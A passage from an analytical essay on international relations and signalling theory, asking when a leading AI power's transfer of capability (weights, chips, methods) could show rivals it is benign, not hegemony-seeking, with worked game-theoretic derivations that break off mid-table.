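# When transferring AI capability separates benign leading powers from hegemony-seeking ones

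## What a leading AI power would have to prove to its rivals

In international relations, reassurance is one state's effort to convince another that their goals are compatible, so that the other has no cause to arm, obstruct or attack. A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) could try to reassure a rival through a transfer, meaning any act that gives the rival AI capability it would otherwise lack. The rival learns something about the leader's intentions from a transfer only if a leader seeking dominance would have refused to make it.

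Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe an American belief that a race is already under way, and quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This channel would not address the larger worry about what the winner would do with its advantage.

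### The security dilemma

Two states can come to fear each other without either being hostile. The classic explanation, from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is that what a state does to protect itself often leaves other states more exposed. For example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that only the German ships posed a threat, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did mean its navy for use against Britain, but the Germans also knew that their own trade and colonies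 would be vulnerable to the British navy in any quarrel, even if Britain had not built it for that purpose.

AI is dual-use in the same way. A government may want powerful systems to defend its networks and speed up its science, but those systems could also break into a rival's networks or design new weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI also can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. So the rival has to guess how large the lead is as well as what the leader plans to do with it.

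### Decisive advantage, and why a rival might move first

A rival has most reason to fear a lead it could never undo. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition, under which the holder can impose its will across every lever of power indefinitely.

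Nuclear deterrence is the usual example. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) recounts that the near-certainty of retaliation has helped deter nuclear powers from large-scale attacks on one another since the late 1950s. Retaliation is only near-certain if enough weapons survive a first strike. An AI system that could find submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile, might remove that near-certainty. Rivals can worry about this even though specialists disagree over whether any system could do it.

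Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the leader uses its advantage to undermine another country's survival. A government that sees this coming has to take any action against the leader before the leader gains a decisive advantage, because afterward it can no longer hurt the leader and its survival depends on the leader's choices. Its options, which can be called opposition, range from containment (denying the leader trade, technology or allies) through sabotage to preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to face a stronger enemy later.

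Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars out of this kind of fear, but they give several reasons to doubt that a rival would go that far. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the leading power's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless. On the other hand, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The doubts seem strong for open war but much weaker for sabotage and containment, which need less provocation, so a leader has reason to fear those long before anyone considers bombing.

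### Two types of leader, and a promise either could make

The rival would not need to do any of this if it knew the leader was harmless. In the simplest picture, the leader is one of two types. A benign, or security-seeking, leader wants to be safe and gains little or nothing from dominating others. A hegemony-seeking leader would use a large enough advantage to dominate its rivals. Only the leader knows which type it is. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of reassurance on a similar division between trustworthy and untrustworthy actors.

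Real governments are more complicated than this, and their intentions can change. Jervis observed that leaders who sincerely accept the existing order still cannot bind their successors to it. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect a state's preferences to become more aggressive as it nears dominance. Even a truthful answer about the leading power's type today may therefore not hold later.

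A leading power does little to prove it is benign by saying that it has no wish to dominate anyone, because a hegemony-seeking power would say the same. The hegemony-seeking power needs its rival's trust even more, since opposition could keep it from achieving hegemony. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", statements that prove little because they require no sacrifice. But they count years of consistent statements as some evidence, though noisy.

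Public promises should be more convincing because breaking one can be embarrassing, but a leading power that breaks one is hard to punish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments among costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions whose sender loses something by backing down. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other states have little leverage over a country that already dominates them.

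Recent statements show how easy it can be to offer reassurance. *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Xi may well have meant it, but a country trying to catch up with a rival would want to say this whatever it planned to do with a lead of its own. Four months later, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Because nobody knows how to check the pledge, a hegemony-seeking power could sign it as easily as a benign one.

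A benign leader therefore needs a costly signal in a stricter sense than CSET's. It must do something that a hegemony-seeking leader would lose too much by doing, so that rivals can tell the two apart. Giving away AI capability may be such a signal.

### What a leader can hand over

The mildest options are money and services made with AI, such as a share of profits or a cheap medical tool. Money alone does not meet the definition of a transfer, because it does not make the rival's own AI more capable. With supervised access, the rival's people use a model that stays on the leader's machines, where the leader can watch them and cut them off. Chips let the rival train and run its own models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. With the training methods, the rival can also learn how to build the next model.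 In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis sort the possibilities into financial proceeds, access to systems, and development resources. They warn that sharing resources could spread powerful technology with both civilian and military uses.

### When reassurance can arise at all

A transfer can reassure a rival only if the two powers are in a situation where reassurance makes sense. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives three necessary conditions for this. Applied to an AI leader and its rival, they are that the rival is uncertain about the leader's goals, that those goals are not too far from the rival's own, and that the rival can protect itself in ways that hurt the leader.

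If Chinese leaders had already concluded that the United States wanted hegemony, they would suspect a trick in any American gift, and if they trusted Washington completely, they would not need one. So a gift can reassure them only if they are unsure. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may be unsure whether decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample others. Only the last doubt concerns the leading power's type. A government that worries mainly about how fast American laboratories are moving will not be much reassured to learn that the current president means well.

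The limit on how far apart the goals can be comes from a consistent finding in formal models of reassurance, reported by Yoder, that the greediest states do not hide their intentions. They value their goals so highly that they pursue them at once and accept the opposition. This finding may not exclude the most ambitious AI leaders, because they may have less reason to reveal themselves by acting quickly. A state that covets a province can seize it today, but a hegemony-seeking AI leader has much less to seize until it gains a decisive advantage. Until then, it may do better to look friendly, however extreme its ambitions. Patell and Guest likewise expect an aggressive state to bide its time.

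Reassurance is also possible between states in an open dispute. Yoder gives the example of the United States, which bargains with China over Taiwan while it is unsure what China wants for the wider international order. An AI leader could refuse to give way on Taiwan and still want Beijing to believe that it does not intend to threaten the Chinese state's survival.

The condition about self-protection probably matters most in the AI case. A sender has a reason to reassure only if the rival's distrust could hurt it. China could respond to an American lead with a crash programme of its own, with cyberattacks on American developers or, at the extreme, with force. Milder responses count too. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that adopts limited containment short of war. If the rival had no way to hurt the leader, a leader of either type could skip reassurance, and by Yoder's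 logic it would do better to look tough and extract concessions. Reassurance therefore makes sense only while the lead is large enough to frighten the rival but not so large that the rival has no effective response.

A hegemony-seeking leader has the most reason to fake benign intentions while rivals can still check its rise. Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims will often cooperate during this period and stop later. American observers faced this problem in the early 2000s. China was cooperating, but a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment and keep growing. AI could reverse the roles. A United States nearing decisive advantage would be the rising power, despite its existing strength, and Chinese analysts would have to judge whether its generosity was sincere or strategic.

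### Three reasons to share

Leaders may also share AI for reasons that have little to do with proving good intentions, such as getting something in return. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside. Clare and colleagues describe a similar bargain, in which countries get access if they adopt common safety standards. They also mention sharing as a way to make "losing" an AI race seem less bad, which would give rivals a reason to race less hard. A hegemony-seeking leader could accept any of these deals if the terms suited it.

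A leading power might also transfer capability to remove its own power to dominate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on controls built into AI hardware, distinguishes two guarantees a state might offer. The first is that AI development will not significantly affect the balance of power among major states. The second is that, even if the balance does shift, the state's AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A transfer large enough to keep the rival level would serve the same purpose as the first guarantee, though the paper is not about giving capability away. The rival could then stop worrying about whether the leader seeks hegemony, because even a hegemony-seeking state could not dominate without a lead.

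When a leader shares AI capability to show its intentions, it relies on the rival to infer that a hegemony-seeking leader would not have made the transfer. The rival then eases its opposition, even though the leader may still be well ahead. The problem of telling benign leaders from hegemony-seeking ones belongs to this kind of sharing, but the rival cannot easily tell why a leader is sharing. The same shipment of chips might be a gesture of goodwill, part of a bargain or an attempt to win market share. It might even extend the leader's power, since Clare and colleagues warn that some arrangements create dependencies that leading states can use to influence recipients. Motives can also mix, as when a very large gift of model weights might both reveal that the leader is benign and leave it too weak to dominate anyone.

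The closest existing analysis is by Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States could commit itself not to trample its adversaries even after gaining the power to do so. Their options include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and housing American chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them if the United States broke its word. They set aside measures that would prevent a decisive advantage from arising, such as deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capability, and leave open whether these would involve better trade-offs.

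In the model in Patell and Guest's appendix, the leader sends a signal and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, however much it gave up to send the signal. Handing over weights or training methods could make that advantage less certain by helping the rival catch up. A hegemony-seeking leader would then be giving up part of its chance at what it most wants. The model has no term for this loss, which many AI transfers could involve.

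## How a costly act separates two types of state

How convincing a sacrifice is depends on how differently it burdens the two types of state, not on its size alone. Economists worked out this logic for job applicants, and political scientists later built a similar argument about states.

### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell good workers from ordinary ones before hiring them. A good worker is worth 2 to the employer and an ordinary worker is worth 1. Applicants can get education, which in this example does not raise their output. Each unit of education costs an ordinary worker 1 and a good worker 0.5 in money, time and effort.

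Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Applicants gain nothing from education beyond y* or from any amount short of it, so each one gets either y* or none, depending on whether the extra 1 in wages exceeds the cost. Reaching y* costs an ordinary worker y*, so ordinary workers decline if y* is more than 1. It costs a good worker y*/2, so good workers accept if y* is less than 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the good workers get the education, and the employer's belief about educated applicants is correct. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types act differently, so that the act reveals the type.

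If education cost both groups the same, every applicant would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Once the groups have separated, raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts applicants no better and makes good workers pay more. If half the applicants are good, everyone would be better off without signalling, because an employer who could not tell them apart would pay them all 1.5, which is more than good workers keep after paying for their education.

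Spence also found pooling equilibria, in which both types act alike and the act reveals nothing. Suppose half the applicants are good, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is an ordinary worker. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, so the employer can't tell the applicants apart and pays them all the average wage of 1.5. Even ordinary workers have 1.1 left after the cost of the education, which is more than the wage of 1 they would get without it.

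Separation also requires an available level of education that is worth getting for good workers but not for ordinary ones. Spence gives an example in which workers can get only one or three units of education. Three units cost a good worker 1.5, which is more than the raise, and one unit costs ordinary workers too little to deter them. Good workers therefore can't distinguish themselves, even though education costs them less.

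### Weapons as signals

Spence borrowed the term "signal" from Jervis's earlier writing on international relations, and used it for personal attributes that people can choose to change, unlike age. In his 1978 essay on the security dilemma, Jervis made an argument much like Spence's, but about weapons and without algebra.

Some weapons, such as Jervis's examples of fortresses and fixed guns, protect a country but cannot carry an attack across the border. As long as they work about as well as offensive weapons, a state that is content with its borders can rely on them, but a state planning conquest cannot. In 1940, France would have lost very little by giving up tanks if Germany had none. Germany would have had to abandon its plans without tanks, even if France had none, because only tanks offered a chance of breaking through the French lines.

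Jervis thought states content with the status quo could recognise one another in this way. Governments infer that a state is dissatisfied with the status quo when its weapons seem to have no defensive use. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the extra arms were for.

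Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that analysts often overlook how a state's strategy affects its adversary's goals and view of the state's resolve. He examined the choice between an offensive and a defensive strategy, among other factors. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, cite Jervis and Glaser for the idea that a state can show benign intentions by investing mainly in defence.

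Aggressors also want defences. Jervis points out that Hitler built a line of forts just as the French did. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their foreign policies once they realised that the forts would stop France from entering German territory. Building forts is therefore weaker evidence of peaceful intent than going without tanks, because a state bent on conquest can use forts too.

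Yoder adds that this signal is weakest when a state gives up the least to send it. If defensive weapons are more efficient, many hostile states will buy them anyway, and only the most extreme will stand out by refusing. If offensive weapons are more efficient, a benign state that forgoes them gets less security for its money.

### Kydd's two types of player

Kydd modeled the problem as a game in 2000 and developed the model in a 2005 book. Both players have a hidden type, benign or hostile, and the hostile type corresponds to the hegemony-seeking leader.

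The benign player's preferences come from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats a lesser meal and the others get nothing. Each hunter most wants everyone to stay, so he leaves only if he fears that someone else will.

The hostile player has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. It does best when it defects (refuses to cooperate) while its partner cooperates. As Jervis puts it, players in this game have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect.

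Yoder and Haynes attached sums of money to these preferences so that people could play the game in a laboratory. In dollars, rounded here to simple fractions, a player receives:

| Outcome | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It defects and its partner cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates and its partner defects | 0 | 0 |

The two players play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each. After the first round, each sees what the other did. α scales all the first-round payoffs, so when α is 0.5 the first round matters half as much as the second. Prior trust, t, is the probability, before anyone has moved, that a player's partner is benign.

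In the second round, a hostile player defects because there is no third round. A benign player would like to cooperate with another benign player but not with a hostile one. If its trust is u, it gets u on average by cooperating and 2u/3 + (1 − u)/3 by defecting, so cooperating is better only when u is above one half. Two benign players who begin with trust of one third will therefore both defect in the second round, although both would rather cooperate, unless the first round raises their trust above one half.

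### Deriving the two thresholds

Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round, hostile players defect, and everyone expects this. The first round then reveals each player's type. This is stable only if neither type can gain by copying the other.

Consider a hostile player wondering whether to fake it. Cooperating in the first round costs it α/3 whichever type it meets. Against a benign partner it gets 2α/3 when it could have had α, and against a hostile partner it gets nothing when it could have had α/3. What it buys is the chance to betray a trusting partner in the second round and get 1, when mutual defection would have given it 1/3. That gain of 2/3 is available only if the partner is benign, so on average it is worth 2t/3. The hostile player refuses to cooperate when

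α/3 ≥ 2t/3, or α ≥ 2t.

A benign player has the same 2t/3 to gain in the second round, because if its partner is also benign the two of them will cooperate and it will get 1 in place of 1/3. But cooperating in the first round costs it less on average. If it meets a hostile partner it loses α/3, exactly as a hostile player would. If it meets a benign partner it comes out α/3 ahead, because it prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage. Its average cost is (1 − t)α/3 − tα/3, which comes to α(1 − 2t)/3. The benign player is willing to cooperate when

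α(1 − 2t)/3 ≤ 2t/3, or α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

This upper limit applies only when trust is below one half. Above that level, a benign player expects to gain from cooperating in the first round, so it cooperates however high the stakes are.

With t at one third, the hostile player refuses to cooperate once α reaches 2/3, and the benign player keeps cooperating until α reaches 2. Between those values, the act separates the types. At α = 1, for example, both types expect to gain 2/9 in the second round by cooperating in the first, but the hostile player gives up 1/3 to do so and the benign player only 1/9.

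The two types differ only in what they stand to gain when their partner is benign. Both value their security and lose equally when a partner exploits them, so an observer can't distinguish them by their fear alone. Only the hostile type gives up a gain by cooperating, because it could have exploited its partner instead. Kydd argues that reassurance works if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. His historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

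### Outside the band

When the stakes are too low, hostile players fake cooperation. With trust still at one third and α at 0.3, a hostile player would give up 0.1 to look benign and could expect to gain about 0.22 if its partner believed it. But if every hostile player cooperated in the first round, trust would stay at one third, benign players would defect in the second round, and faking would gain nothing. Yoder and Haynes describe the result as a mixture in which hostile players sometimes fake and benign players sometimes trust. Cooperation is then some evidence of good intentions, but a benign player who relies on it will sometimes be exploited.

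Complete pooling on cooperation, in which benign and hostile players all cooperate in the first round, requires initial trust of at least one half. Benign players will then cooperate in the second round even if they learned nothing in the first, so every hostile player benefits from cooperating until then. An observer would see only cooperation until the hostile players defect in the second round.

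When the stakes are too high, benign players stop cooperating as well. At α = 3, with trust at one third, a benign player who cooperates loses 1/3 on average, which is more than the same expected gain of 2/9. Both types therefore defect in both rounds. This is also a pooling equilibrium, so neither player learns the other's type. If both players are benign, each gets a total of 4/3 when it could have had 4.

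Even within the band, the types might not separate. Yoder and Haynes note that the game has another equilibrium at every level of trust and stakes, in which everyone always defects because everyone expects the others to. Like Kydd, they dismiss it as unrealistic because benign players who trust each other enough would choose the more profitable outcome. That seems reasonable for two players who understand the game, but less obviously safe for governments that have spent decades expecting the worst of each other.

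### Too cheap to believe or too dangerous to send

Kydd argues against offensive realists, scholars who hold that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and so have to compete for power. Yoder and Haynes describe the offensive realists' main objection as a "Goldilocks problem". When states feel secure, hostile ones can safely cooperate too, so cooperation is little evidence that a state is benign. When states feel insecure, even benign ones don't dare to cooperate. Offensive realists think conditions rarely or never fall between these two extremes.

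Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state that wants to show benign motives must often do things that leave it more vulnerable to potential aggressors. He argues that this remains a serious problem even when defence is easier than attack, although earlier writers had hoped it would ease. In those conditions every state adopts defensive forces, whatever its motives, so a benign state has to make very large concessions to stand out. He finds that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive forces can be told apart from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage.

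Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, is more pessimistic, and argues that neither a state's behaviour nor its domestic character is a reliable guide to what it intends. Kydd was one of four scholars who replied in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

Kydd's answer to the Goldilocks problem follows from the two thresholds. The upper threshold is the lower one divided by 1 − 2t, where t is the level of trust. When t is above zero and below one half, the divisor is less than one, so there are always some stakes between the two thresholds. Kydd concluded in the 2005 book that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", as long as they start with something smaller and work up to the important issues once they trust each other.

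| Prior trust | Hostile player refuses from α = | Benign player cooperates up to α = |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Logically, this seems to defeat the claim that no middle can exist. It is much less encouraging as practical advice, because the band gets very narrow just when reassurance is most needed. Suppose a benign state estimates trust at 10% and picks a first step worth 0.22. If trust is really 12%, hostile states will fake any step below 0.24, so this one won't distinguish the benign state from them. A state would have to know its rival's suspicions to within a couple of percentage points, which no government does. Spence's problem of lumps adds to the difficulty. A player in Kydd's game can pick any stakes, but a state has to choose among the available treaties, withdrawals and concessions,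 and perhaps none of them is the right size.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the premise that both types lose equally when a partner exploits them. As an illustration that goes beyond Kydd's model, a benign state might lose λ times as much as a hostile one, perhaps because the hostile state has been arming and is harder to hurt. The benign state's average cost would then be α[λ(1 − t) − t]/3, which stays below the hostile state's α/3 only while λ is less than (1 + t)/(1 − t). With trust at one third, a benign state could lose up to twice as much as a hostile one before the band disappeared, but with trust at 10% the limit falls to about 1.2 times. So if the states were suspicious enough, a fairly small departure from equal losses would bring back the offensive realists' problem.

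### Costs that fall on both types

The ideal signal would cost a benign state nothing. Yoder explains that states can come close to this when they make threats. A leader who publicly promises to fight, in front of voters who would punish a retreat, risks that punishment only if the promise is a bluff. Political scientists call this tying hands, in contrast to sinking costs, where the sender bears a cost up front whether it is sincere or not.

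Reassurance mostly involves sunk costs. Yoder reviews the signals other scholars have proposed, such as cutting forces, passing up easy expansion and signing arms control agreements, and finds that they usually leave even a benign sender worse off. An arms control agreement has to favour the rival to be convincing, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. A state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour may also become more exposed to another. Benign states therefore send weaker signals, which hostile states can copy more easily.

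A state does not necessarily make its gesture more convincing by accepting an extra fixed loss. Suppose that cooperating in the first round also exposes either type to a third country, which lowers its payoff by 1/9. With trust at one third, the band of stakes in which only benign players cooperate moves from between 2/3 and 2 to between 1/3 and 1. The extra loss deters hostile players at lower stakes, but it does the same to benign players. If the loss rises to 2/9, it cancels everything a benign player could expect to gain from being trusted, and the band vanishes.

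### What the hostile state hopes to gain later

α measures the stakes of the first round relative to those of the second, so the same gesture can stop separating the types when the second-round stakes grow. At α = 1 and trust of one third, cooperation separates the types. If the second-round stakes double, α falls to 0.5, below the threshold of 2/3, and hostile players begin to cooperate in the first round to appear benign.

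A hostile state that expects a very large prize will accept sacrifices that would have exposed a less ambitious one, unless the sacrifice reduces its chance of winning the prize. This helps explain why a hostile rising state can look friendly for now. Kydd's players are as strong in the second round as in the first, and Yoder argues that models without shifts in power make reassurance look easier than it is. But Yoder and Haynes had earlier pointed to extensions of Kydd's model in which benign states can still reassure a declining rival.

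## The condition an AI transfer must meet

In Patell and Guest's models, a leader close to decisive advantage can never show its rival that it is benign through an up-front sacrifice alone, however large. A hegemony-seeking leader gains more than a benign one by avoiding a preventive war, so it will give up at least as much to look harmless. A transfer can distinguish the two only if it also makes the leader less likely to achieve dominance.

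### Why an up-front cost fails

In the game, the leader first chooses an amount m to spend on a signal. The rival sees m and either starts a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by c, or holds back. If it holds back, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it is worth V to a hegemony-seeking leader and nothing to a benign one. Domination would hurt the rival more than war, so the rival attacks any leader it is sure would dominate it.

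The payment cannot separate the types. If it did, benign leaders would pay m and hegemony-seeking leaders would pay nothing, so the rival would trust every leader that paid and attack every leader that did not. A benign leader gains nothing from paying except avoiding a war, so it would pay only if m were at most c. A hegemony-seeking leader that paid would avoid the same war and also gain V, so it would refuse only if m were at least V + c. No amount can be both at most c and at least V + c.

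For example, if war means a loss of 15 and decisive advantage is worth 100, a benign leader will give up as much as 15 to be trusted, and a hegemony-seeking leader as much as 115. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the hegemony-seeking leader would therefore also deter the benign one.

In Spence's example, good workers could distinguish themselves because education cost them half as much. Here both types give up the same amount, and near a decisive advantage the hegemony-seeking type, which the rival wants to screen out, gains more from appearing benign. Patell and Guest adapted their game from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), in which a state tries to prove that it is willing to fight. A state that cares a great deal about a disputed territory gains more when its opponent backs down, so in that game the sincere type will give up more to be believed.

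Patell and Guest attribute the difference to the fact that the holder of a decisive advantage can fight with almost no risk of losing. A hegemony-seeking leader that has fooled its rival therefore faces no dangerous war afterward that might cancel the gain.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon distinguished signals whose cost a leader bears up front from tying hands, in which the leader bears a cost later and only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this distinction mixes two questions: when the sender bears the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Answering them separately gives four kinds of cost.

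| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the final cost depend on its later conduct? | Can it separate the types in Patell and Guest's games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Never |
| Installment | Later | No | Never |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Only in one special case |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Only in the same special case |

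Quek illustrates installment costs with American nuclear bases abroad. Building a base is a sunk cost, but the United States must also keep paying for guards and specialists, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. An example of a reducible cost is the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which President Kennedy announced in October 1962 during the Cuban missile crisis. The evacuation was a cost whether or not war followed, but it would have reduced American losses in a war, so it made the threat to fight more believable.

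Patell and Guest reverse the idea of reducible costs to fit reassurance, so that the leader recovers its money by not using its decisive advantage. For example, the leader might place assets in escrow with a third party.

Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. A hegemony-seeking leader that expects to win V will accept some unavoidable costs along the way. Tying hands, such as publicly promising not to dominate anyone and facing a penalty of m for breaking the promise, fails because the leader can decide later whether to comply. A benign leader never incurs the penalty, but a hegemony-seeking leader can make the same promise. Even if the penalty turns out to be too high and it has to behave, it has still avoided a war. A reducible cost also lets it decide later how to behave.

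Promises with penalties can still protect the rival without revealing which type of leader it faces. If the penalty is at least V, leaders of both types make the promise and keep it. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They are discussing pledges not to build superintelligence, but a pledge not to use it against a rival would face much the same problem.

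Quek also tested whether ordinary people respond to these costs, in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each person read about a country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 (the maximum) to the threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable at 10, but only reducible costs did so at 2. The experiments involved threats between imaginary countries, so they provide little direct evidence about reassurance. But if people judge reassurance in the same way, a rival's public might find a costly gesture convincing even though a hegemony-seeking leader would willingly have made it.

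### A leader that would rather fight now

In the table's special case, Patell and Guest give a hegemony-seeking leader an extra loss, r, if it obtains a decisive advantage and doesn't use it. Such a leader might fear that the rival will build its own powerful AI, erase the advantage and start a more dangerous competition.

Now a promise can separate the types if the penalty is at least V + c and r is at least c. With the numbers used above, the penalty must be at least 115 and r at least 15. A hegemony-seeking leader that made the promise would later lose at least 15 whether it broke the promise or kept it. It would lose 15 by fighting now, so it is no better off promising than refusing and accepting the war. The benign leader makes the promise and loses nothing.

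The same fear does not make sunk or installment costs effective. Once a hegemony-seeking leader has incurred them, it can use its advantage without penalty, so it never suffers the loss r.

This exception is little comfort because the penalty has to exceed the full value of dominance, and a penalty that large would already have kept a less fearful hegemony-seeking leader peaceful. The extra fear adds only information about the leader's type, which the rival gets by going to war.

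### Signals that change the contest

In these games, a signal cannot change the leader's chance of reaching a decisive advantage, but an AI transfer might. Writers on military crises have faced a similar difficulty.

Economists' classic example of a sunk cost is burning money, but Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases of states sending sunk-cost signals. They argue that states would sooner spend the money on improving their chance of victory, or on paying some of the costs of a war in advance. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, similarly argues that mobilising troops is expensive whatever happens next, but also raises the odds of winning because its main purpose is to prepare for fighting. Slantchev could think of few pure sunk costs in a crisis, apart perhaps from military exercises held far from the likely war zone.

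A model that fixes the odds of winning can wrongly predict when war is likely. In such models, war becomes more likely as the informed side expects to gain more from fighting. In Slantchev's model, where mobilisation changes the odds, a different pattern can appear, in which states that care little about the dispute do not mobilise and those that care moderately mobilise and attack. The states that care most mobilise so heavily that their opponents give way without a fight.

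An AI transfer also changes the later contest, but in the other side's favor. Any leader that gives away its best model loses some income and security, as with a sunk cost, but only a hegemony-seeking leader minds hurting its chance of dominance. Yoder makes a similar distinction about military restraint, which makes any state somewhat less secure but also reduces its power to exploit its rival, a power that a benign state hardly values.

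A transfer can separate benign leaders from hegemony-seeking ones only if it lowers the leader's chance of dominance. Handing over an old model, or a narrow medical one, probably leaves that chance unchanged. If so, the transfer is only a sunk cost, and the no-separation result applies to it in full.

### Deriving the condition

The condition below is an illustration worked out for this report. It is modeled on Patell and Guest's games but not taken from any published paper. The leader either makes a transfer or refuses. We assume for now that the rival opposes the leader only if the leader refuses. The leader loses c if the rival opposes it, and s in security and income if it makes the transfer. These losses are the same for both types of leader, so the types differ only in how much they want to dominate.

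A benign leader has a simple choice. It loses s by making the transfer and c by refusing, so it makes the transfer if

s ≤ c.

A hegemony-seeking leader also has to think about its chance of reaching a decisive advantage that it can use. Without the transfer this chance is p0. The rival's opposition stops it with probability q, so if it refuses, the chance falls to (1 − q)·p0. If it makes the transfer, the rival holds back but the chance is only p1. Since a decisive advantage is worth V to it, it refuses if

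(1 − q)·p0·V − c ≥ p1·V − s.

The act separates the types when both statements are true, which can be written on one line:

0 ≤ c − s ≤ V·[(1 − q)·p0 − p1].

The left-hand part says that opposition must cost the leader at least as much as the transfer does. The right-hand part is easier to read after some rearranging:

p0 − p1 ≥ q·p0 + (c − s)/V.

The left side is how much the transfer reduces the leader's chance of dominance, and the first term on the right is how much the rival's opposition would reduce it. The transfer must therefore reduce that chance by more than opposition would, and the last term is the extra margin required. The margin is needed because the leader also saves c − s by making the transfer, which gives hegemony-seeking and benign leaders the same incentive to make it.

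Patell and Guest's result is a special case. For a pure sunk cost, p1 equals p0, because incurring the cost does not affect the chance of dominance. The bracket in the condition then equals −q·p0, which is negative whenever opposition has any effect, so no cost of any size meets the condition.

Their no-separation result also holds when q is 1, as it is in their game, where a preventive war always stops the leader. The bracket then equals −p1, so the condition fails for every transfer that leaves the leader any chance of dominance. A hegemony-seeking leader that expects to lose everything by refusing will settle for whatever chance remains. Separation therefore requires both that the transfer reduce the chance of dominance and that the rival's opposition can fail.

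### A worked case

Let decisive advantage be worth 100 to a hegemony-seeking leader. Suppose its chance of getting there is 0.5 without the transfer and 0.1 after it, and that opposition has a 0.4 chance of stopping it. Opposition costs the leader 15 and the transfer costs it 5. None of these numbers is an estimate of anything real. The payoffs are:

| Leader | Refuses and faces opposition | Makes the transfer |
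|---|---|---|
| Hegemony-seeking | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 15 | 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 |
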